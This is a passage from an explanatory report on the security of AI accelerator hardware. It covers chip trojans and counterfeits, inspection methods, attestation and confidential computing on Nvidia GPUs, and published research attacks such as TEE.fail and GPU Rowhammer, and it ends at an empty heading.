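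Experts disagreed about how much to believe. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the first story plausible but not real. He argued that if spies had planted the chip in large numbers, someone would have published a photograph of it. In *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021), he was far more accepting of the second account, while Fortune (2021) criticised its "squishy sourcing".

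An FBI investigation would show only that officials were suspicious. Schneier's point about the photograph still stands, because no malicious chip from a Supermicro board seems to have surfaced in the eight years since. The allegation therefore remains unproven, but it was costly for Supermicro, which moved manufacturing out of China because customers were worried.

### Documented counterfeits

Counterfeits are much better documented. ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect electronic parts, recorded 748 in 2025, according to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*. That was down from 1,055 in ERAI's *2024 Annual Report*, though 248 of those came in one batch from the US government. About 69% of the parts reported in 2025 were suspected counterfeits, and the rest failed to meet their specifications in other ways.

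These reports are voluntary, and the original manufacturers submitted only 4% of them, so they can't show how many counterfeits are on the market. Akhoundov suggests that advanced AI parts are harder to fake because they are complex and tightly regulated. But Supermicro, which builds AI servers, first appeared in ERAI's reports in 2025. ERAI doesn't say which Supermicro parts were involved.

Fraudsters have faked Nvidia's consumer graphics cards well enough to fool an experienced repairer at first. heise online's *Almost perfect forgery* describes a supposed RTX 4090 that contained a falsely labelled older GPU and sanded-down, relabelled memory chips. The repairer concluded that only a graphics-card factory could have done such work. Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* reported a similar fake earlier.

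A card like this cheats its buyer but is a poor tool for spying, because it doesn't work. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, an owner of two H100 data-centre chips worried that unexpected warranty stickers meant the cards were counterfeit or refurbished. The reply recommended verifying the chip's identity using its built-in key. That would expose a relabelled older GPU, but a genuine chip with a trojan could still pass.

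### Checking a design before manufacture

Engineers first describe a chip in a programming-like language, and software then turns the description into a layout. Before the layout is made, engineers can still examine every signal and fix a fault cheaply. They have three main ways to look for security problems at this stage.

- Simulation runs the described circuit on a computer with chosen inputs and compares the results with what should happen. It can find a fault only if one of those inputs sets it off.
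- Formal verification proves mathematically that a rule holds for every possible input. An example of a rule is "an unprivileged program can never write to this register". The proofs become very hard for large circuits, so engineers usually check one block at a time. They can also miss a trojan that breaks no rule they thought to write.
- Information-flow checking labels sensitive data, such as a secret key, and follows the label through the circuit to see whether the data can affect an output where it doesn't belong. Some legitimate circuits also set it off. An encrypted message depends on the key, for example, so engineers have to approve that flow by hand.

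Writing the rules and tests takes a lot of expert time. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys how language models can help by listing what needs protecting in a design, suggesting attacks, and writing tests and formal rules. The survey rates test planning among the most practical uses for now, because engineers can review a plan before relying on it. It also warns that models hallucinate, so a generated rule is useful only if it runs and restricts the design.

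The survey includes a case study on the Nvidia Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), whose design Nvidia has published. An automated AI workflow examined the module that receives configuration requests and passes them to other parts of the chip. Each 50-bit request contains an address, data and two control flags, but nothing that shows whether the sender has permission.

The workflow then wrote tests and ran them in simulation. The module accepted all 31 requests and forwarded 30 of them (29 writes and one read) to working parts of the chip without checking the sender's privileges. The other request was for an address with nothing assigned to it. Hasan and colleagues suggest blocking unauthorised requests before they reach the module, or adding a check inside it.

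The case study didn't find a trojan or show that anyone could attack a complete product. The missing check may be a reasonable design choice if another part of the chip keeps untrusted programs away from the module. The test covered only that module, and NVDLA is separate from the GPUs that Nvidia sells to data centres. The study showed that the workflow can produce a working test. It didn't measure how many problems the AI missed, so it doesn't establish how far an engineer could trust a clean result.

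None of these methods can detect a change made after the design leaves the company. Finding such a change requires examining the finished chip.

### Comparing a finished chip with its design

An examiner can grind and etch away the back of a chip until the lowest layer shows, photograph that layer with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the layout, but this destroys the chip.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on four chip generations. One team made ten small changes per chip, each adding a logic cell or replacing one with another. It made them in the design files because the finished chips could not be altered, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. A second team had to find the changes without knowing where they were. Its task was the same as if the chips had been altered, because it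 was looking for any difference between chip and design.

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

In total, the searchers found 37 of 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Dirt caused some of the false alarms, since a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. Puschner and colleagues hoped that better microscopes and software would solve the remaining problems.

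In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images with a method that compares the positions of the tiny metal contacts in each cell. It found all 40 changes and raised fewer false alarms on every generation except 65 nanometres.

The 2023 test used randomly chosen changes, however, and an attacker could choose more carefully. Dorschel and colleagues compared the types of cell and found five pairs in the 28-nanometre library that do different jobs but have identical contact patterns, and one such pair in each of the 40- and 90-nanometre libraries. The two cells in a pair typically give opposite outputs. Their Ibex trojan uses these look-alike cells, so this type of image can't reveal it, however sharp. More expensive imaging that shows the chemical treatment of the silicon might.

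Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike as they shrink, but they tested only one library per generation and none below 28 nanometres. Leading accelerators are made with much newer processes.

The size of accelerator dies is a more certain obstacle. Puschner's images of the 28-nanometre chip covered slightly less than one square millimetre. At the same speed, a single microscope would need about 3.4 years to image an 800-square-millimetre accelerator die, and the same error rate would produce about 300,000 false alarms. Several microscopes could share the work, but smaller features would also need finer images. Imaging time also depends heavily on the microscope's settings. A table in the University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists times from a few minutes to almost 31 days for a chip 1.5 millimetres square.

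### Electrical tests

Electrical tests are much cheaper and leave the chip intact. The tester measures the chip's speed or power draw and compares the results with those from a "golden chip", one known to be sound. Someone must first verify the golden chip, which may require imaging other chips from the same batch.

Small trojans can easily escape these tests. Two replaced cells would make up about 0.00014% of a chip like Puschner's 28-nanometre one, and normal differences between chips affect power use far more than that. A designer can build in sensors that detect changes, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that a malicious manufacturer could alter the sensors too. Parvin and colleagues propose reading the circuit's activity with light, which needs no physical contact.

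Counterfeits often pass electrical tests. In ERAI's 2025 data, 24% of suspected counterfeits had passed an electrical test, 12% had failed one, and the rest had no reported result. Visual checks and X-rays caught parts that electrical tests alone would have missed.

### How many chips to inspect

Because imaging destroys the chip, a buyer can examine only a sample. If a share p of the chips is altered and the buyer inspects n chosen at random, the chance of missing every altered one is:

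P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them. Sampling 300 cuts that chance to 5%. An eight-GPU server costs roughly $400,000, so destroying 300 finished accelerators for inspection could waste up to $15 million of hardware. The manufacturer could inspect chips more cheaply by sampling bare dies before packaging.

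The formula assumes that an inspection always recognises an altered chip. If inspection succeeds only 70% of the time, as on Puschner's 28-nanometre chip, the chance of finding no altered chips in 300 inspections rises from 5% to 12%. The chance could be higher still if every altered chip contains the same pair of look-alike cells, because an inspection method that misses the alteration in one chip will miss it in all of them.

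Random sampling also works badly against a targeted attack. Suppose a maker ships 100,000 accelerators and an attacker alters only the 80 going to one defence ministry. A random sample of 300 would have a 79% chance of missing all 80, and the maker would have to destroy about 3,700 chips to reduce that chance to 5%. If the attacker alters the chips during shipping, samples taken at the factory won't include any altered chips.

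The ministry would do better to inspect its own delivery. If all 80 chips are altered, examining any one of them is enough to find the change. The same is true of a change to the masks, since every chip printed from them contains it. Sampling is therefore most useful against attacks that alter the most chips, provided the change is visible.

Supermicro's investigators partly allowed for this problem in 2018. According to Supermicro (2018), the "representative sample" of boards they tested included the type shown in Bloomberg's article and boards that the named companies had bought. Their result makes widespread tampering less likely, but it can't rule out that a few altered boards went to other customers.

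### What prevention costs

The precaution with the least overhead is to leave look-alike cells out of the design. An attacker could still insert one, but it would replace a cell that looks different, so imaging could reveal it. Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine types of cell from their 28-nanometre processor, which increased the chip's area by 0.013% and changed its speed and power by less than 0.05%. On an 800-square-millimetre accelerator, the same proportional increase would add about 0.1 square millimetres. Dorschel and colleagues also recommend strict control over who can open or change layout files, which would make tampering harder.

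Split manufacturing goes further by dividing the work between two foundries. The first makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and a second, trusted one adds the upper wiring. The first foundry never gets the full circuit plan, so an attacker there has trouble working out which cells to change. The protection is incomplete because design software places connected cells close together, which lets the attacker guess many of the missing connections. The second foundry must also align its wiring precisely with another company's wafers, and each failure wastes an expensive wafer. Nobody appears to make a leading accelerator this way, so no realistic cost estimate exists.

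Trusted fabs limit who can touch the files, masks and wafers. The US Defense Department accredits suppliers for sensitive chips, and in 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme meant to supply advanced chips for defence. Few buyers other than governments could pay for such an arrangement, and a designer who depends on TSMC's process can't easily move to a trusted fab elsewhere. Even a perfectly run fab would manufacture a trojan hidden in a third-party design block, and it can't control what happens to the chips after they leave.

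To keep provenance records, each company that handles a chip logs its serial number, when it arrived and who received it next. If an accelerator changes hands six times and each check takes half an hour of work at $60 an hour, the checks cost $180 in total, less than 0.4% of the price of a $50,000 accelerator. Good records can also expose large-scale fraud. Omnetics, a connector maker, discovered that distributors in China were offering more of its products than it had ever made.

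The people who keep a chip's records can falsify them, and a fraudster can copy a genuine serial number onto another chip. Tying each entry to a secret key inside the chip makes copying much harder. Buyers also have to use sellers who keep such records, and may have to pay more or wait longer when accelerators are scarce. ERAI advises testing parts without a traceable history thoroughly, because more than a third of the parts reported to it in 2025 were still in production and available from authorised sellers.

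## How a chip proves its identity and protects data in use

A secret key inside a chip lets the chip show a remote user which firmware it is running. The key also helps that user set up encrypted links that the machine's operator can't read. These uses matter most to people who rent accelerators. Both depend on the chip's root of trust, the small part of the chip, including the key, that all its other security checks rely on.

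### Secure start-up

Secure boot stops a chip from running firmware that its maker didn't approve. The maker signs each piece of firmware with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes the firmware, the signature no longer matches.

The first check needs a starting point that an attacker can't replace. Designers therefore build the first program into the chip as read-only memory. They also fix the public key, or a short fingerprint of it, in the silicon. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed what happens next on Nvidia's H100:

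1. A small security processor starts from its read-only memory and checks the signature on its own firmware. Some boards have a separate chip that checks this firmware too.
2. The security processor checks a loader for the GPU's control processor and lets it run.
3. The loader copies the control processor's main firmware into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.

The hardware then blocks changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). To run altered firmware on the GPU, a reseller would need Nvidia's signing key or a flaw in one of these checks.

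### Attestation

A remote user can't watch a machine start, so they need evidence of what the chip is and what software it is running. Attestation provides this evidence as a signed statement.

To produce the evidence, the GPU first calculates a hash of each piece of firmware and of important settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the data change. An H100's report has room for 64 of these measurements.

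The GPU then signs the report with a key that it generates at start-up. It generates this key by combining measurements of its firmware with a secret identity key, unique to each GPU, that Nvidia burns into the chip during manufacture.

The user's software, called the verifier, must next check that the signing key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU. It follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's signing key up to Nvidia's root certificate. Each certificate confirms the key below it. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

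Finally, the verifier downloads Nvidia's list of expected measurements for that firmware and driver and compares them with the report. A fresh random number in each request stops an operator from replaying an old report. If everything matches, the user can send data. Nvidia also offers a remote service that can do these checks.

A mismatch can result from a repair rather than an attack. Nvidia can repair some GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes the measurements. Nvidia warns that older drivers don't recognise this repair and reject the GPU even though it is sound. A hospital that relies on attestation therefore needs someone who can investigate a failure, or it may lose the use of a working machine.

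| Step | What it prevents | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only first program | An attacker replacing the code that makes the first check | The program has no serious bug, because nobody can correct it later |
| Signature check at each stage | The chip running firmware that someone altered in shipping or resale | Nvidia keeps its signing keys secret |
| Measurement and comparison | An unexpected version running unnoticed | The versions on Nvidia's list are safe |
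| Signed report | An operator inventing the measurements | Nobody can extract the GPU's keys |
| Certificate chain and revocation check | Another device posing as an Nvidia GPU | Nvidia certifies only genuine chips and quickly revokes stolen keys |

Nearly all these assumptions involve trusting Nvidia, which designs the chip, signs the firmware, issues the certificates and publishes the expected measurements. Attestation can therefore protect a user from a dishonest operator or reseller, but it can't resolve doubts about Nvidia itself, such as the Chinese regulator's suspicion of the H20.

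### Confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs

Cloud customers usually work in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares hardware with others. The cloud operator's software can normally read everything in it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, so that a hospital, for example, could process patient records on a rented machine without exposing them to the operator.

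The protection starts in the CPU, where Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator's software doesn't have. Nvidia extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and continued it in Blackwell.

The CPU and GPU establish trust through the virtual machine. The CPU first produces an attestation report, which shows the remote user what software the virtual machine is running. That software then checks the GPU's certificates and report. The user needs both reports because software altered by the operator could falsely report that the GPU had passed. The Nvidia driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU also agree on a shared secret. On an H100, they use it to derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.

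Data travels encrypted from the virtual machine to the GPU through shared memory. The GPU decrypts it and stores it unencrypted in its own high-bandwidth memory, because the arithmetic units can't work on encrypted numbers. A firewall on the GPU blocks the operator's software from this memory. Physical access is also difficult, because the memory is inside the chip's package and opening the package risks destroying the chip.

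In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, data crosses the links between GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts these links for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, so it better protects a sensitive model split across several GPUs.

Gu and colleagues also found gaps in the H100's protection. The GPU and driver encrypt the contents of commands but leave much of the accompanying information readable, such as each command's status. An operator could use this information to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some commands. The team recommended encrypting the accompanying information too, and reported its findings to Nvidia.

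The same team tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's main control area. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia doesn't publish what most of these positions do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them matters. Much of the software is also closed-source, and Gu and colleagues couldn't assess the path that ordinary CUDA programs use.

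Confidential computing doesn't guarantee access to the machine. An operator can still cut the power or disconnect the network, and Nvidia leaves such attacks outside the system's scope. A hospital that rents a GPU still needs a contract and a backup, even if the GPU is perfectly protected.

### What the protection costs in speed

Estimates of the slowdown from protecting data in use range from less than 1% to about 40%. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data and commands, since the GPU's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed.

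*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work on one B200 server with protection on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tests two language models on one H100. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) also uses one H100, but repeatedly replaces the model in its memory with another.

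| Study | Work | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on B200s, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on B200s, standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Wang and colleagues | Inference on an H100, 7-billion-weight model | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | Inference on an H100, 30-billion-weight model | 17% |
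| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Inference on an H100 with frequent model changes | 31–41% |

The last three rows are converted from published figures, which express the gap as a share of the slower, protected speed. Wang and colleagues, for example, report 17.7% and 21.1%. They also found that users waited 22% longer for the first token from the smaller model and 28% longer from the larger one.

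In the B200 experiments, the slowdown from confidential mode depended heavily on how software sent instructions to the GPU. Each instruction from the CPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in this mode. In a test program that imitated a language model, confidential mode raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds when the program sent instructions one by one, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds when it recorded them all in advance and sent them as one group. Training still slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

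Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which appears to have a commercial interest in reporting a small performance loss. But they also published their poor results, and their paired tests are still good evidence that careful engineering can remove most of the loss. A small hospital is more likely to run standard software, so it should plan for a larger loss until it has measured its own.

Suppose the hospital rents eight H100s at the November 2026 median of $3.39 an hour each, or about $19,500 for a 30-day month. If each GPU runs a separate copy of a model and loses 17% of its throughput, the hospital needs about 20% more GPU time for the same work, which adds roughly $4,000 a month.

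### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, several research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the CPU's part of this protection. They placed a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory modules to observe or interfere with the traffic. The first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory.

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, then extended the approach to DDR5 memory, which current servers use. The name refers to trusted execution environments, the protected areas that confidential computing creates. The team built its interposer for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple tools, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

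The underlying weakness is that these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so under one key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted pattern. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them and sometimes learn a secret from the repetitions. Nvidia's encryption of the link between CPU and GPU avoids this by changing one of its inputs for every message.

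TEE.fail broke guarantees from three companies:

- Intel. The team extracted a key that underpins attestation from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With that key, it could sign false reports for software running without any protection.
- AMD. The team extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, despite a newer AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the operator's software.
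- Nvidia. The team passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a different computer, while running AI work with no protection at all.

The GPU's report was genuine, and the researchers didn't extract a key from a GPU. But the user had relied on the CPU's report to know that the software presenting the GPU's report was trustworthy. Once the researchers could forge the CPU's report, the user could no longer tell from the GPU's report where their data was going.

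Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind were never within the scope of their protection. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), listed three generations of its server processors as affected and did not change the company's position. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reported both replies but none from Nvidia. Two months earlier, Nvidia's white paper had listed protection against interposers on DDR memory among its goals for confidential computing.

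Owners can't fix the weakness with an ordinary update. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it couldn't change the memory encryption in existing processors through microcode, the processor's internal low-level software. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware fix isn't realistic for now. Intel (2025) recommends an integrity-checking mode on some newer processors. This mode helps against attacks like Battering RAM, which make two addresses point to the same memory, but it doesn't stop an observer from recognising repeated patterns.

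The remaining remedies concern physical access to the machine. Users can accept only processors listed as being in known, guarded buildings. TEE Anchor proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it controls, so that a key stolen from a machine elsewhere isn't enough to pass as one of them. A tamper-proof enclosure could also keep an interposer out.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. The risk varies with the operator. A large cloud company has guards, staff checks and a reputation to lose, while a user who picks the cheapest H100 offer may know little about who can open the server. Confidential computing still protects that user against software attacks, but the user must still trust the people with physical access to the server.

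### A second way in through the management controller

Most servers have a small extra computer called a baseboard management controller. It has its own processor, memory and network connection, and it works even when the main machine is off. Technicians use it to restart servers, install firmware and operate the machine remotely, and an attacker who takes it over can do the same.

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in controller software from AMI, which supplies many server makers. An attacker who could reach the controller could bypass its login and then install malicious firmware or permanently disable the server. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. The affected machines included HPE's Cray XD670, a server that holds eight Nvidia GPUs.

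AMI released a fix the same month, but a server wasn't protected until its maker had built the fix into its own firmware and its owner had installed it, usually with some downtime. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Owners can reduce the danger from similar flaws by keeping controllers on a separate network that can't be reached by customers or from the internet.

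Confidential mode limits what a compromised controller can do to a GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block the controller's paths to customer data and give it only basic health information. The controller can still switch the server off, so a flaw like AMI's could let an attacker make the machine unavailable even when the data stays safe.

### Signatures that an update can't replace

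Making the first program permanent protects it from tampering, but it also means the maker can't replace the program's signature algorithm if that algorithm becomes weak. An attacker who learned to forge those signatures could make the chip accept malicious firmware as genuine. The maker could update later stages to use a better algorithm, but the chip would still make its first check with the old one. Identity keys have a similar problem, because a chip can't securely introduce a new key by signing it with an old key whose signatures attackers can forge.

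This became a more pressing concern on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. These standards are designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics.

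Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses affect any accelerator's start-up or attestation. Either way, the practical response is to find out which algorithms each device uses and which of them an update can change. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the deadline for changing their own systems to the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, backed a faster change. Software can meet such a deadline more easily than chips, which may take years to design and then stay in a data centre for five more.

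Post-quantum signatures also take more space. A signature in the strongest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 bytes for a 384-bit elliptic-curve signature, a common kind in today's chips. The larger size is trivial for a server but awkward for a start-up processor with very little memory.

Hash-based signatures are another option, and their security depends on little more than the hash function. One type, LMS, has a small public key and simple signature verification, which suits read-only memory. But each LMS private key can make only a limited number of signatures, and the signer must never reuse any part of it. A manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year can track which parts of the key it has used. This would be much harder for a GPU that signs attestation reports all day, so the GPU needs a scheme like ML-DSA.

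Designers also have to choose a signature algorithm that will stay secure for the life of the chip. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no working products, but a chip with HAWK in its read-only memory would have been permanently weakened. A safer design requires two signatures based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to forge both.

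Owners of accelerators already in use can restrict who may install firmware and keep management networks separate. If a board has an external security chip, the maker may be able to add a newer signature check that runs on that chip before the GPU starts. If neither is enough, the owner has to replace the hardware, which could be slow and expensive while accelerators are scarce.

### Open security designs

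Two projects publish designs for the root of trust, so outsiders can examine the part that all the other checks depend on.

OpenTitan, which Google and several partners launched in 2019, is a complete security chip that can sit on a server's motherboard and check firmware before the main processor starts. The non-profit lowRISC manages the project. OpenTitan became commercially available in 2024, and the first program it runs can require a hash-based post-quantum signature in addition to an ordinary one.

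Caliptra is a block built into larger chips, such as CPUs and GPUs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022. It measures the first firmware to run, holds the chip's identity key and signs attestation reports. Its second version added hardware for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme, and can check both an older signature and a post-quantum one on the same firmware.

Open designs let researchers read the circuits and the first program the chip runs, instead of inferring them from patents and experiments as Gu and colleagues had to do with the H100. Outsiders can then find mistakes before the chip is made. Chipmakers can also share one well-tested design, although a flaw in it would affect all of them. Attackers can read the design too, but it is supposed to stay secure as long as the keys are secret.

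Publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. OpenTitan's processor is Ibex, the open-source processor in which Dorschel and colleagues designed their hidden trojan. To look for such a change, a buyer would need the chip's final layout, which usually contains the foundry's confidential cell designs and stays private even when the rest of the project is open.

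## Memory faults and data leaks in shared accelerators

Attestation can show that an accelerator is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not what another customer's program is doing on the same chip. That program may be able to corrupt other customers' data, read what they left in memory, or learn about their work from small delays. Researchers have demonstrated all three attacks, mostly on workstation and consumer cards rather than the newest data-centre accelerators.

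### How customers share an accelerator

Many jobs are too small to fill an accelerator. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes of memory, while an H100 has 80. If seven customers split an H100 at the November 2026 median rent of $3.39 an hour, each pays about $0.48. Sharing also helps in a shortage, because one chip can serve several small users.

Operators combine several methods to keep customers' work apart:

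- Time-slicing makes programs take turns on the processor, often for a quarter of a second each. A program's data can stay in the chip's memory while the others run.
- Memory protection gives each program its own set of addresses. The GPU translates these into physical locations using page tables, which it stores in its own memory. A program that could alter its page tables could reach everyone's data.
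- Hardware partitions split the chip itself. Nvidia's version, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), creates up to seven partitions, each with its own processing units and its own section of memory.

Under time-slicing, two customers' data can sit in neighbouring rows of the same memory chip.

### How Rowhammer flips bits

DRAM stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row many times a second. Opening a row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. If a program opens one row thousands of times between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. This effect is called Rowhammer. Memory protection doesn't prevent it, because the attacker's program only opens rows that it is allowed to use.

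Researchers have attacked CPU memory this way for over a decade. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do it on a separate graphics card. They tested three Nvidia GPUs with error correction off, spending 30 hours on each of four memory banks per GPU.

| GPU | Type | Memory | Bit flips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | Workstation | GDDR6 | 8 |
| RTX 3080 | Laptop | GDDR6 | 0 |
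| A100 | Server | HBM2e | 0 |

GDDR6 graphics memory, unlike HBM, sits on the circuit board around the GPU. The weakest cell in the A6000 flipped after a nearby row was opened about 12,300 times within one 23-millisecond refresh period.

### Why one flipped bit can ruin a model

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. Five of those bits, the exponent, set the number's scale. The highest exponent bit is 0 in any weight smaller than 2, and nearly all weights are. Flipping it to 1 usually multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and dominates the calculation. Flipping the lowest bit of the same weight would change it by only about 0.00003.

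Lin and colleagues tried this on five image-recognition models, making up to 50 attempts per model so that the flip landed on different weights. When the flip hit the highest exponent bit, each model's accuracy in its worst attempt fell to 0.12% or less, about the same as guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. Flips in less important bits changed accuracy by no more than 0.08 percentage points.

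An owner would quickly notice a model that gets everything wrong. The attack could therefore interrupt a hospital's service, but it would be a poor way to make the model give plausible wrong answers.

### From damaged data to control of the server

In 2026, researchers extended the attack to the whole server by flipping bits in page tables instead of weights. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a bit flip on an A6000 to let an ordinary program read and change all of the GPU's memory. They stole secret keys from Nvidia's post-quantum cryptography library and copied a language model's weights. They also changed a single instruction in one of Nvidia's mathematics libraries, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero without changing the weights.

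The program then exploited flaws in Nvidia's driver to gain root access, or full control of the host computer. This worked even when the computer's IOMMU, which limits the areas of main memory a device can reach, was switched on. Rowhammer is therefore a risk even to people who don't share a GPU, if they run a program from an untrusted source.

In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported GPUBreach and two similar attacks by other teams, GDDRHammer and GeForge. Those two also took control of the host, but only with the IOMMU off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge also worked on a consumer card, the RTX 3060, where it caused 1,171 bit flips.

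All of these attacks required error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra check bits with the data. On the A6000, one byte of check bits protects 16 bytes of data, enough to correct one flipped bit or detect two. Three flips can look like a single error, in which case the circuit "corrects" the wrong bit and the program continues with bad data. Nvidia recommended ECC as the defence after GPUHammer, which produced only single flips.

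In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then found a way to cause far more flips, including several close together. With ECC on, they hammered four banks of an A6000 and got 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it missed. The triple flip gave them root access even with the IOMMU on. The double flips did so only with it off. ECC detected the double flips, but the GPU keeps running for up to 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, and the exploit needed less than one. Preparing the attack took about four days.

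The table compares the five attacks on the A6000. The flip counts were all measured with ECC off.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Root access to the host | Works with ECC on | Works with IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No | No | Not applicable |
| GeForge | 18 | Yes | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Yes | No | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Yes | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a triple flip |

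### Which chips showed no flips

Lin and colleagues also found bit flips on the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000, which belong to the same generation as the A6000. The A5000 had the highest rate, about 378,000 per gigabyte. They found none on several GPUs that cloud companies rent out, including the A10, L4, L40 and A30. The A30, like the A100, uses high-bandwidth memory. Their list of tested GPUs doesn't include the H100, H200 or any Blackwell accelerator.

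Finding zero flips is only moderately reassuring. The 2025 method produced eight flips in four banks of an A6000, and a better method a year later produced about 57,000 in the same number of banks on the same model. The A100's memory also has built-in error correction, which may have hidden single flips. According to the GPUBreach paper, Nvidia has warned in a security notice that GPUs from several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, may be affected. However, no one has yet publicly demonstrated Rowhammer on a leading AI accelerator.

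### Data left in memory

A program can also leak data by finishing without erasing its memory. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, January 2024) described such a leak in GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google confirmed that it also affected some GPUs from Imagination. The leak involved local memory, a small, fast store next to the processing units. When one program ended, the next could read whatever it had left there.

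On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer card, the attacker could read about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a piece of the victim's work. For a language model with 7 billion weights, this added up to 181 megabytes per question, enough to reconstruct most of the model's answer. The attack worked only if the victim used a model with published weights, because the attacker needed a copy to interpret the data.

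Nvidia and Arm said their GPUs were not affected. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks in Nvidia's chips, which may be why Nvidia had already dealt with the problem. AMD later disclosed a separate leak in its GPUs' larger main memory. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* says that Linux drivers have included a fix since kernel version 6.10, and that products using ROCm, AMD's software for AI and scientific computing, are probably not affected.

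### Timing and contention

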